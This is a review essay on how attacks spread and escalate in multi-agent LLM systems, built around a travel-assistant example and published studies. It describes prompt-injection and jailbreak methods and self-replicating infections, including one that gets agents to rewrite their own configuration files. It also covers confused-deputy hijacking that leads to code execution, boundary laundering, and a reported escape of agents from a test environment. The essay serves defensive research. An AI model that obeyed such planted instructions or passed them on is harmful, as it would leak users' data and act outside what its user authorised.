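# How multi-agent AI systems change the scale, visibility and containment of attacks

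## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A multi-agent AI system is a set of two or more AI agents whose outputs can affect one another. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools, memory or messages. Organisations have practical reasons to connect agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a personnel agent that processes a new hire and must coordinate with an IT agent that provides access and a finance agent that sets up payroll.

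Surveys of AI safety often claim that connecting agents makes attacks worse. The full claim is that harmful content, biases and hallucinations (fluent but false statements) spread from agent to agent, either by accident or because an attacker arranged it, and that this makes attacks on such systems more covert and harder to mitigate than attacks on one agent. Most of the support comes from demonstrations in which a doctored image corrupts agent after agent, a message blocks every agent it reaches, or malicious agents win the others over in a debate. These demonstrations show that an attack works against a group, but testing the claim also requires a comparison with what the same attack would do to one agent.

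Other papers make similar claims. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argued that network effects can rapidly spread privacy breaches, disinformation and jailbreaks, and that adversaries can more easily evade oversight by dispersing an attack over many agents. Schroeder de Witt also called these problems understudied, so the argument is better read as a research agenda than as a finding. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that hallucinations can spread too, because other agents can take one agent's false statement as valid input and reinforce it by building on it. They reasoned from earlier studies and reported no measurements of their own. More recently, *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026) lists "untrusted coordination" among the sources of structural risk in agent systems.

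One reason to doubt the claim, which Reid and colleagues give in a footnote, is that agents that vote on a decision or average their outputs can correct any single agent's errors. Interaction could therefore raise or lower the risk, and which it does in a given system is an empirical question.

### A travel assistant, divided

A travel booking assistant illustrates most of the concepts. Reid and colleagues list it among the typical uses of a single agent, where one model interprets the request, calls the booking services and completes the purchase. The same work can be split among several agents. For example, a customer might ask for a hotel in Lisbon under 150 euros a night and want the confirmation sent to a colleague. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task, hands the parts to other agents and combines their results. Here, it gives the search to a web reader, the reservation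 to a booking agent that holds the customer's card details, and the confirmation to an email agent with access to the address book.

The agents in a multi-agent system may all run on the same underlying model. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines these systems by how their agents interact, regardless of how many models they use. The agents must be separately addressable, and their outputs must be able to affect one another. An agent that samples several answers, or criticises its own plan before acting, still counts as one agent.

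A system's *topology* is the pattern of who can message whom. In a *star*, the web reader, the booking agent and the email agent each talk only to the orchestrator. In a *chain*, the web reader passes its findings to the booking agent, which passes its own to the email agent. In a *mesh*, every agent can message every other. With four agents, the star and the chain have three links each and the mesh has six; with a hundred agents, the star and the chain have 99 each and the mesh has 4,950. An attacker who has got something past the web reader needs two handoffs to get it to the email agent in the star or the chain, but only one in the mesh. In the star, all traffic passes through the orchestrator, so an operator can check it there, but whoever controls the orchestrator can reach every agent.

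Two kinds of attack come up often. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a hotel's web page might contain a hidden sentence that tells any AI reading it to send the customer's itinerary to an outside address. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something it was safety-trained to refuse, as when a customer words a request so cleverly that the email agent writes a fraudulent message. Even a model that is very good at refusing harmful requests may comply with the injected instruction, because sending an itinerary is an ordinary task for an email agent and the problem is that the instruction came from an attacker rather than the user.

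Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions an attacker can hold, some of them inside the system. In the assistant's case, the attacker could control content the assistant reads, use the assistant as a customer, control one of its agents (such as a booking agent from a dishonest supplier), or control the shared machinery, such as the router that delivers messages or the memory that all the agents use.

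All of these are attacks *on* a multi-agent system. A criminal can also attack *with* one, using one agent to find targets, another to write the lures and a third to try the stolen passwords, against victims who may have no agents at all. Schroeder de Witt treats such offensive uses separately from threats to agent systems, which is sensible because terms such as "scale" mean different things in the two cases. In an attack on the travel assistant, scale is the number of agents or customers that one planted page affects. In an attack by a team of agents, it is the number of victims that one criminal can work on at a time. Some attacks are of both kinds, as in the 2023 *Evil Geniuses* study, where cooperating agents wrote malicious prompts for use against other agents.

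### Three claims that can come apart

"Worse" in the survey claim covers attacks reaching further, being noticed less, and being harder to stop and undo. Any one of these can be true without the others. A message that makes every agent it reaches repeat itself endlessly would spread quickly through the travel assistant, but the operator would know within minutes because the assistant would stop making bookings. An attacker who alters a single price on its way from the web reader to the booking agent might escape notice for months, but the damage would not spread, and the operator could reverse it with a refund.

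To show a change in reach, a study has to keep the point of entry the same and measure how far the effect spreads. *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (2024) tested an existing method for corrupting a single agent's memory over 150 rounds in groups of 6, 20 and 100 agents, and found that it achieved less in larger groups. The paper's explanation is that such methods have no means of spreading the harmful content, which fades out as the agents talk. A large group can therefore dilute an attack, and reach depends on whether the attacker has found a way to get the content copied from one agent to the next.

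Testing whether attacks on multi-agent systems are harder to notice requires measuring the share of attacks that a given monitor catches, at a given rate of false alarms, with one agent and with several. A paper can call an attack stealthy without measuring this. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) studies an attacker who intercepts and changes messages between agents, and describes this attack as much stealthier than two alternatives. One is planting a malicious agent, which a defender can find by checking the agents' profiles, and the other is feeding the system a malicious input, which a filter can catch. The comparison covers only attacks on multi-agent systems, and a single agent has no messages between agents to alter, so it doesn't show whether a group is harder to monitor than one agent. The paper adds that a monitor reading every message might well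 detect the tampering, though it would use extra computation and block some legitimate messages.

The test of whether an operator can stop and undo an attack is the state of the system after the operator has found and removed its source. If the web reader copied the planted sentence into a shared memory, deleting the web reader doesn't remove the sentence. But a single agent with a long-term memory has the same problem, so a fair test would have to give both systems the same memory.

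### What an attack success rate counts

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal. The rate depends on how an attempt and a success are defined. An attempt might be one planted page, one message, one agent or one complete booking. A success might be that the web reader repeats the planted instruction, that the email agent drafts the message, or that the message is sent. Yang and colleagues found the term used for different units and events, and concluded that a rate of 60% in one benchmark is comparable with 60% in another only if the definitions match.

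A reported success rate can depend heavily on whether the study measures one step or the whole attack. As an invented example, suppose the planted instruction has to get through three steps: the web reader takes it up, the orchestrator passes it on, and the email agent acts on it. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of runs. Two studies of the same system could therefore accurately report 60% and 22%. The rate for the whole system can also be higher than the rate for one agent. For illustration, suppose ten agents each read the page and each has an independent 10% chance of obeying. The chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

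In that second case, ten agents that never communicate would also give 65%, because the increase comes from having ten chances instead of one. Researchers who compared ten connected agents with a single agent would wrongly attribute the increase to the connections. A single agent is the right comparison for measuring the effect of having more agents, but measuring the effect of interaction requires a comparison with ten agents whose links have been cut.

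### Four roles that interaction can play

Reid and colleagues distinguish two effects of interaction between agents. It can make existing failures more or less likely, and it can create new ones. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play, and give the comparison that would identify each one. The basic comparison is with a *single-agent baseline*, which runs the same attack on one agent with the same model, task and tools.

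If a single travel assistant with all the team's tools receives the planted itinerary instruction and sends the itinerary to the outsider about as often as the team does, the failure is **inherited**. The interaction between agents contributes nothing, and the fix is the same as for the single agent. *Breaking Agents* (2024) contains a likely case. It used planted instructions to make agents malfunction in two multi-agent settings and found results comparable to those with single agents. In one setting, an agent that read spreadsheet files passed information to an agent that handled email. The spreadsheet agent was fairly resistant to the attack, but an attacker could still use it to pass the attack on to less resistant agents. So even when success rates are similar, the agent that malfunctions may not be the one the attacker reached first.

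An **amplified** effect is a failure that a single agent can also suffer but that interaction makes likelier, wider, longer-lasting, more privileged or more damaging. For example, the email agent might ignore an instruction it reads on a web page but obey the same instruction when the orchestrator restates it as a task. Comparison with the single-agent baseline can identify this effect too, provided that the study measures the dimension it makes a claim about. A higher success rate, for instance, is not evidence of longer persistence. The single agent must also be closely matched to the team. If it has no email tool, the team will look more dangerous because it can do more. Yang and colleagues warn that a change of architecture often alters the topology, shared memory and permissions together, so a difference in results has several possible causes. They also audited 44 security evaluations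 and found that most of those for which this was the relevant baseline lacked it.

The result may also fall below the baseline. For example, if an orchestrator reduces the hotel's page to a name and a price before instructing the email agent, it drops the planted sentence without detecting the attack.

In a **composition effect**, no single part produces the failure. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) built a system much like the travel assistant, in which a client agent splits a request and sends the parts to remote agents for flights, hotels and so on. Their attacker controls a phrase in the user's request and some text in the hidden instructions of one remote agent, each designed to look harmless. They ran the system with neither, with only the phrase, with only the hidden text, and with both. A composition effect should give a high success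 rate with both and a rate near zero in the other three conditions, and they report that false activations did stay low. They counted an attempt as a success only if the phrase reached the compromised agent and the hidden text took effect there, which they verified by looking for a reserved marker in that agent's output. The marker makes the count reliable, but it is a proxy for harm, because it can appear without anyone losing money or data.

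This four-way design is the right one for showing that the combination matters, but it less clearly shows that using several agents matters. Both pieces end up in one agent's prompt, and a single travel assistant with the same tampered instructions and the same phrase in its request might fail in the same way. The division of work determines whether the pieces end up in the same prompt at all, and it affects who can see both. Adding a fifth condition, in which a single agent receives everything, would isolate the contribution of dividing the work.

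Finally, some failures are **structurally multi-agent** because they involve a relation among agents. For example, the travel assistant might use two booking agents from rival suppliers that are supposed to bid independently for the customer's business but agree to keep the price up. A lone agent cannot collude, so the single-agent baseline is undefined rather than zero. Yang and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep the system intact in such cases and vary the relation, for instance by removing or masking a communication link. If the two bids stay high and equal after the operator cuts the channel between the agents, messages over that channel cannot be what keeps them high. The more likely cause is something the agents share, such as the same model or the same source of price data.

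## How one compromised agent infects others

On its own, the hidden sentence on the hotel's web page compromises only the agent that reads it. To reach the others without planting more text, the attacker can add an instruction telling any agent that reads the text to repeat all of it in its own output. The web reader then copies the text into its report, and the orchestrator copies it from there into a task for the email agent. The email agent, which can write to anyone in the address book, then reads the task.

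Researchers describe such attacks using the vocabulary of disease. An agent is *infected* if it carries the planted content and passes it on, and each transfer from one agent to the next is a *hop*.

### What the cycle needs

At every hop an agent has to read the planted content, obey it and repeat it, and another agent has to read the copy.

An attacker can usually put text in front of only a few agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a large team, outsiders can reach only the outward-facing agents, while agents deeper in the team may have more authority. To reach those agents, an attacker needs content that spreads from one agent to another.

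Getting an agent to obey malicious instructions is ordinary prompt injection, which also works on a lone agent, so multi-agent systems inherit this part of the attack. A group of agents can spread the attack further.

An infected agent has difficulty passing on malicious instructions because language models shorten and paraphrase, and the copy has to work as well as the original. If the web-reading agent reports only that the page contained some odd instructions, the infection probably ends there. Attackers have found ways to avoid relying on the model to copy the text. In some systems, the software forwards a stored image or file automatically, so the copy is exact whatever the model writes. In others, the infected agent only has to pass on a link, and the next agent fetches the full text from the attacker's website.

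The next agent must then read the copy and act on it. If that agent has a long memory and retrieves only a few items at a time, the planted text must be among them.

### The epidemic model

A standard equation for diseases that people can catch more than once also works for agents. Suppose that agents interact in rounds, and let *i* be the share of agents that are infected. The share in the next round is

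*i* + *b*·*i*·(1 − *i*) − *g*·*i*

The transmission rate *b* is the average number of agents that one infected agent would infect in a round if all the others were clean. The cure rate *g* is the share of infected agents that become clean again in a round, for example because an operator resets them or the content drops out of their memory. The factor (1 − *i*) accounts for contacts with agents that are already infected, which cause no new infections.

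While *i* is very small, (1 − *i*) is almost 1, and the infected share multiplies by about 1 + *b* − *g* each round. A small infection therefore grows only if *b* exceeds *g*. If it grows, it levels off at a share of 1 − *g*/*b*.

The ideal case for an attacker is that infection always passes between partners (*b* = 1) and no agent recovers (*g* = 0). If every agent talks to one random partner per round, an agent stays clean only if both it and its partner were clean, so the share of clean agents is squared each round. In a population of a million agents with one infected, the infection reaches about 1,000 agents (0.1%) after 10 rounds, 3% after 15, about 65% after 20 and 98% after 22. An operator who checks a few agents at random would probably find nothing for most of this time.

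With *b* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.5, the infection shrinks instead under the same equation. Even if the attacker starts with 100,000 of the million agents, about 50,000 remain infected after 5 rounds, 27,000 after 10 and fewer than 9,000 after 20. If operators cure only a tenth of infected agents per round instead of half, the infection settles at 75% of agents, even though it is no more contagious.

The equation describes averages, so chance can change the outcome when few agents are infected. A single carrier can recover before it infects another agent, even if *b* is larger than *g*.

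*b* is the number of contacts an agent makes per round multiplied by the chance that a contact infects. Content that succeeds in 2% of contacts has *b* = 0.02 if each agent talks to one other per round, but *b* = 1 if each agent broadcasts to fifty. A low success rate per message therefore doesn't make a system safe if its agents send many messages.

### Demonstrations from 2024 and 2025

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) derived an equation of this form for an attack that spreads through a doctored image. The simulated agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that accepts images and text, and chatted in random pairs. In each chat, retrieval software chose an image from one agent's album, and that agent sent it with a question. The other agent answered and saved the image in its album. The researchers altered an image so that the software would choose it whatever the topic,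 and so that any agent that saw it would produce a particular harmful sentence. Because the software passed the image on, every copy was exact.

Only the agent asking the question could infect its partner, so even a perfect image had a *b* of 0.5. With one of 256 agents infected at the start, between 81% and 91% were producing the harmful sentence in round 16, depending on the variant of the attack. The equation with *b* = 0.5 and *g* = 0 gives 83%, which is a good fit. An attacker who had to jailbreak agents one per round would have reached at most an eighth of them after 32 rounds. Both cases have the same number of agents and differ only in the copying, so the comparison isolates the effect of contagion.

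The paper is best known for simulating a million agents, nearly all of which became infected within 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing, that run started with 1,024 infected agents rather than one. By the paper's formula, starting with one would have added about 14 rounds, so the larger starting number makes little difference to the result.

An infection can also travel as text. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated a chain of agents in which one read an email, PDF or web page and others, such as a summariser and an editor, worked on the result. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari planted text that told each agent to repeat it, and compared this with a version without that instruction. For scams, malware links and manipulated content, they counted an attack as successful if the last agent produced the malicious output without revealing the planted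 text.

When every agent could see the full message history, self-copying raised the attack's success rate with GPT-4o by only 14%, presumably because later agents could read the original text anyway. When each agent saw only part of the history, attacks without self-copying rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying attacks did about 20% worse than with full histories but still reached the end of the chain. Copying therefore matters most in systems where agents see little of one another's work, which might otherwise look safer.

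Data theft needed at least three agents to cooperate: one to read the planted document, one to fetch the data and one to write code that sent the data out. With full histories and more than three agents, the version without self-copying stole data more successfully, by about 8% on average. Lee and Tiwari suggest that having to copy the text as well made the job too complicated.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, with one infected at the start. The infection reached every agent after an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10, 6.3 in a town of 20 and about 11 in a town of 50. It spread this way only if the planted text also made the model overrate the text's importance when choosing which memories to keep using. Otherwise the model rated the text's importance at about 2 out of 10, the agents retrieved other memories instead, and the infection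 died out after three turns. In the equation, forgetting had pushed *g* above *b*.

A natural defence is to label each message with the name of the agent that wrote it, so that the next agent doesn't mistake it for a request from the user. Lee and Tiwari call this *LLM Tagging*. On its own, tagging reduced the attack's success by only 5%. The reason is probably the one that makes ordinary prompt injection work: a model can know that a text came from an email and still do what the text says. Tagging worked much better in combination with other defences:

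- With *marking*, which inserts a special symbol to set agents' text apart from the user's, no attack succeeded. Marking alone let 76% through once the researchers had adapted the attack to it.
- With an added instruction never to modify the user's instructions, 3% of attacks succeeded.
- With the user's request repeated after each agent's message, 16% did.

These figures come from handwritten attacks. Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated attacks can get past such defences, so the zero does not guarantee protection against them.

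An infection can do damage without harmful content. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) spread a message that made each agent repeat itself indefinitely and pass the message on, so the system stopped doing useful work. They built simulated groups of 3, 5 and 10 agents with two open-source frameworks (AutoGen and Camel) and four models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They ran ten trials of each combination and measured the share of agents that ended up blocked.

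With ten agents, CORBA blocked between 30% and 92% of the group. That share was lower than with three agents in all eight combinations of framework and model, so the attack's spread between agents didn't fully offset the larger group size. A simpler attack that also told agents to spread a repeated action blocked 31% to 64% of ten agents, and it did slightly better than CORBA with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a separate test, six agents talking freely were almost all blocked within 20 turns.

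Zhou and colleagues also describe the attack as hard to detect, because a language model acting as a monitor intercepted it less than a quarter of the time. But they had told the monitor to look for violence, pornography and other safety hazards, so it is unsurprising that it usually missed a harmless message repeated forever. A simple counter of repeated messages might do better.

### AgentWorm: an attack on software in use

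These early experiments used toy systems, but *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attacked an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, an open-source program that people use to run a personal agent on their own machine. OpenClaw agents can run commands, edit files and post in group chats, and the project reported more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. The researchers connected several OpenClaw agents through a simulated chat channel on an isolated network.

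The attack gets an agent to write the planted instructions into its own configuration file, which OpenClaw loads as trusted text every time it starts. Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the instructions, carried them out after a restart, and then passed them on in an ordinary conversation. Each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns. Of 2,250 trials across five models, 63% succeeded. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5, with DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super in between. Retries helped the attacker. With Kimi-K2.5, only 22% of trials succeeded on the first attempt, compared with 40% within three.

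How the infection travelled made a large difference:

| Route from agent to agent | Success over all five models | Average chain length (maximum 5 hops) |
|---|---|---|
| Link to an attacker's web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| Recommended add-on from the public marketplace | 82% | 4.8 |
| Instructions typed out in a message | 55% | 3.0 |

The typed version faded soonest because each agent reworded it. For example, an order from a "coordinator" became a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions grew vaguer. The web page and the add-on stayed the same at every hop. The chain lengths probably overstate the attack's reach, since the paper's default model for such tests was MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five.

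Zhang and colleagues then used a variant of the epidemic equation to project the spread through 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle. If operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, the infection is projected to settle at 95% to 97% of all agents. If they clean up half, it still settles at 37% to 58%. These figures are extrapolated from the laboratory success rates and assume that every infected agent can mount the full attack, including retries, on five peers in every cycle, and that all the agents run with default settings. Zhang and colleagues concede that real spread would be slower, because other messages would compete for the agents' attention and people in the chat might notice a request to change a configuration file.

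In tests, blocking the commands that the planted instructions tried to run kept the agents from doing harm on their machines, but they still infected other agents at nearly the same rate. Turning on OpenClaw's sandbox, which confines an agent's actions to a disposable environment, cut the attack's success rate to zero because the agent could no longer change its real configuration file. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub had the sandbox turned on. Most of those files were templates and backups rather than live systems, so the share among users could be different.

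### How well the assumptions hold

The most alarming curves rest on four assumptions: any agent can meet any other, all agents run on the same model, infected agents are never cured, and agents usually comply with malicious instructions. Each assumption raises *b* or lowers *g*.

**Random pairing.** Working agents tend to have a few fixed contacts, and who can message whom affects how far an infection spreads. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested teams of six agents that shared a coding project, one of them infected with an idea that it tried to spread. When the infected agent could message only one teammate, which could message the rest, the idea usually didn't spread past that teammate. They also found that agents with no task or identity of their own were more susceptible, so simulations in which agents only chat, such as *Agent Smith* and the *Prompt Infection* town, probably overstate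 how easily working agents are infected.

If only a share *s* of the agents can catch the infection, contacts with immune agents don't spread it, so the transmission rate falls from *b* to *s*·*b* while few agents are infected. With *b* = 0.8 and a cure rate of *g* = 0.2, the infection dies out if more than three quarters of the agents are immune. If nobody cures the infected agents, immune agents slow the spread but cannot stop it from reaching the susceptible ones.

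Mixing models helps only if some of them are immune to the particular attack. Gu and colleagues designed an image to work on both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, another image model, and it infected almost all of a population split evenly between the two. In *AgentWorm*, none of the five models was close to immune. Differences in software gave more protection. A direct copy of the OpenClaw attack failed on Hermes Agent, an independently developed framework that loads add-ons only when it needs them. After the researchers redesigned the attack, it succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the equivalent route on OpenClaw with the same model. An attacker facing a varied population therefore has to do more work, but may need to do it only once per framework.

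The agents in *Agent Smith* recovered on their own because each album held a limited number of images and old ones dropped out. In round 16 of one test, 54% of agents were producing the harmful sentence when albums held two images, compared with 78% when they held ten. But many agents now keep files and long-term memories, and infections stored there don't fade by themselves. In *AgentWorm*, no infected agent removed the planted instructions during five restarts. The cure rate *g* then depends on people finding and cleaning the agents, and Yang and colleagues note that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread. Because *g* is largely a guess, nobody can say with much confidence whether the infection rate *b* exceeds it in a real system.

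**High compliance.** Stronger safety training can greatly lower *b*, at least for openly harmful content. In coding teams tested by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. They counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end. The more capable models seemed to resist better, though the paper notes that the models also differ in other ways. It concludes that such infections are a "real but currently limited risk".

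In the same experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, which rejected AI supremacy, readily took up a devotion to whales and passed it on. As with the planted itinerary instruction, safety training does little against content that looks harmless. *AgentWorm* concludes that the content of the planted instructions made no difference to success. That is roughly true of its averages, but content evidently does affect what some models accept. GLM-5 accepted typed instructions to collect information about its machine in 62% of trials and instructions to take orders from a remote website in only 16%.

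A more capable model can also spread an infection more effectively. When attacks failed in *Prompt Infection*, GPT-4o had usually ignored the planted text, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had more often garbled it or made some other error. Once compromised, GPT-4o carried out the attack more accurately. Better training makes a model less likely to obey the planted text, but better general ability makes a model that does obey more likely to produce a working copy, so *b* could rise or fall.

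*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) suggests that recent models remain vulnerable to an attack that uses inconspicuous instructions. It simulated people who send one another reports and other files, but whose personal assistants never communicate with each other. Text planted in a file gets an assistant to remember to run every new file through an outside service before sharing it. The attacker controls that service, which inserts a fresh copy of the text into each file. In the larger simulations, the infection reached 60% to 80% of the assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, with chains of up to eight hops. The researchers tuned the wording separately for each model, so the result applies to a determined attacker who knows the target. The attack also needs assistants that can send files to arbitrary websites. If an operator forbids that, the assistants have to reproduce the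 text from memory, and it degrades with each hop.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the immunity that Papadopoulos and colleagues found. Their infected agents tried to win others over to a cause, while the assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* only had to follow what looked like an office procedure. A brief warning about self-spreading ideas made the coding agents almost completely immune, but the strongest of three sets of written security rules in *AgentWorm* reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. The OpenClaw agents often found the rules and the planted instructions in the same trusted file and followed whichever gave more concrete steps. The transmission rate therefore depends on the model, the attack and the system together, and a model that resists one infection may spread another.

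**Agents outside the laboratory.** These experiments all ran in simulation or on isolated machines, so they don't measure how often infections pass between agents that people are using. *AgentWorm* comes closest because it tested the version of the software that people install, but its chat channel had no ordinary traffic or human readers. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a real incident from 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and operated inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for days before anyone detected them. It cites the incident as evidence that restrictions on network access can fail, rather than as a case of one agent infecting another. To document an infection between deployed agents, an investigator would need to find the same planted content in agents with different owners, along with logs showing that one agent wrote the copy the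 next one read.

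## How trust between agents turns outside content into privileged action

Planted text can do damage deep inside a team of agents without copying itself. When agents divide a task, they constantly act on one another's reports, so an attacker who can influence a report may get an honest agent to carry out the harmful action. The risk is greatest when an agent with few permissions reads outside content and agents with many permissions rely on its reports.

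### The confused deputy

In computer security, a *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an office assistant for everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the assistant is, because it does administrative work there. The assistant becomes a confused deputy if it uses its own access to answer the employee.

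In this case, the database correctly identifies the assistant, and nobody has stolen a password. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) states, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

In a prompt injection, the person who wrote the planted text lacks permission for the action it requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists some ways this differs from the same problem in older software. The request arrives as ordinary prose in a document or email rather than as an explicit command, and whether the model acts on it depends on the prompt and on chance. The authority to act is also spread across users, operators, agents and outside services.

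People can be fooled in much the same way, for example by a forged memo from the finance director. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that language models are particularly susceptible, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them, which for most agents in a team is another agent.

### A hostile page in the travel assistant

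Suppose the customer from the earlier example wants a hotel in Lisbon, with the confirmation sent to a colleague. The attacker has hidden a note on one hotel's page claiming that the hotel confirms bookings only after its "verification desk" receives the guest's full itinerary, and has given their own address as the desk's.

The web reader summarises the page, reporting the price, the cancellation terms and the need to send an itinerary to the verification desk. The summary is accurate, and the web reader has no email tool, so it cannot do any harm with one itself. But the summary omits that the note was hidden, and it no longer separates the hotel's claims from the web reader's own findings.

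The orchestrator then plans from this report. It tells the email agent to send the confirmation to the colleague and the itinerary to the verification desk, which is sensible if the report is right. This handoff turns a claim on a web page into an instruction and loses the record that the customer asked for only the first email.

The email agent has never seen the page. It receives a routine task from the orchestrator, which it treats as its user, so it sends both emails. The mail server verifies the agent's credentials and delivers the itinerary to the attacker.

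A handoff between agents can lose a limit on authority as well as the source of a request. In a similar example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user lets an orchestrator summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user gave permission only to read. Yang and colleagues make the general point that a run can be unsafe even when each exchange is valid on its own, because a summary or delegated task can omit information that a later decision needs.

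### Code execution in 2025

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman et al., 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this mechanism. The researchers attacked several existing multi-agent frameworks by planting content of the kind these systems process from web pages, files and email attachments. The content was meant to influence which agent the system called next and what that agent did, which is known as *control-flow hijacking*. The agent that read the content only had to pass on something that led the system to call an agent that could run code, so it didn't have to do anything harmful itself.

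With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the attacker's code ran in 58% of trials on Magentic-One, a team of agents from Microsoft, and in 90% on Data Interpreter, a data-analysis system from the MetaGPT project. Each trial was one run of the whole system, so these rates cover the whole attack rather than a single step. Once the code runs, the attacker may control the user's machine or take data from the agents' environment.

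Triedman and colleagues also found that hijacking worked even when the individual agents resisted direct and indirect prompt injection, and even when they refused to perform harmful actions. This suggests that a team's vulnerability does not come only from weaknesses in its individual agents. In the travel assistant, the web reader is never asked to send anything and the email agent never sees a suspicious web page, so each could pass a test of its own resistance while the team might still fail.

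The experiment had no single-agent baseline, however. Triedman and colleagues tested hijacking, a harmless task, an open request for the harmful action and previously known injections on the same multi-agent systems. Because the systems stayed the same, the results show that hijacking gets past resistance that stops cruder attempts. Given the same content, a single agent with a web browser and a code tool might have refused to run the code, or it might have run it more readily, since the attacker would have had only one model to mislead.

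*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) comes closer to comparing the same attack on a single agent and a multi-agent system. It found that GPT-4o was fairly cautious about running planted code as a single agent, and reports that a multi-agent system amplified the attack. But the researchers also adapted the planted text for the multi-agent test, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. The adapted text might have worked better on the single agent too.

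Some direct evidence also suggests that models trust other agents too much. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), one agent sent a malicious command, with no disguise or persuasive story, to another agent that had terminal access. Every model tested ran it. The paper concludes that models appear to apply different security policies to requests from agents than to requests from people. The result shows how many models ran the command, not how often each one did, and the test covers only the last handoff, after an agent has already decided to send the command. The difference in policies does explain why that handoff may be the easiest one for an attacker to exploit.

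### What newer models do

GPT-4o is now an old model, so the rates of 58% and 90% are best treated as historical, but the mechanism has persisted. A few months after the original experiment, the security firm Trail of Bits released a set of working demonstrations (*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, 2025). *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tried 14 types of attack on a system of six agents and reported a success rate of 31.2%, which four changes to the system's architecture reduced to 4.2%.

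*Beyond Single-Model Injection* describes a compliance agent that adopts an injected instruction, and says this failure cannot occur in a system with a single model. But a single model can read the same document and take the same harmful action, so the harm to the victim can be the same. The claim is true only in the literal sense that a single model has no other agent to mislead.

The clearest recent evidence comes from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which starts from a defence called CaMeL. CaMeL splits the work inside one agent between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text such as emails and web pages. Text planted by an attacker can therefore corrupt a summary but cannot add a tool call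 to the program.

Peters-Gill and colleagues gave this protection to each of three agents running on GPT-5.2: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. They asked the system to send a summary of job applications to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their programs exactly. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. The planning model wrote a program that sent the Slack message and then emailed the data to the outside address.

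They call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted data becomes trusted input by crossing from one agent to another. The attack works almost entirely because the task is divided between agents. A single agent protected by CaMeL would have kept the database's contents away from its planning model throughout, so the planted text could not have added the email.

They also offer a proof that the gap is general, assuming only that agents are flexible enough to carry out ordinary requests to use their tools and pass on the results. Under that assumption, no hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source can guarantee that planted text cannot add actions, even if each agent can guarantee it alone. The proof shows that the guarantee fails for some request, but not how often such failures happen. They were rare in the benchmark. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9%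 of the time with no defence and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL protection. With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without a defence.

These figures suggest that recent models resist the attacks in a standard benchmark much better than GPT-4o resisted hijacking, but they don't measure a decline from 58–90%, because the systems, tasks and attacks all differ. The GPT-5.2 example shows that a determined attacker can still succeed.

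### Would one agent be safer?

A sceptic can object that a single agent holding every tool has the same weakness, or a worse one. If the travel assistant were one agent, the model that read the hostile page would also hold the email tool, the customer's card and the address book, so the attacker would need no handoffs. Splitting up permissions is a standard defence. It follows the principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s and says that each component should have only the permissions its job requires.

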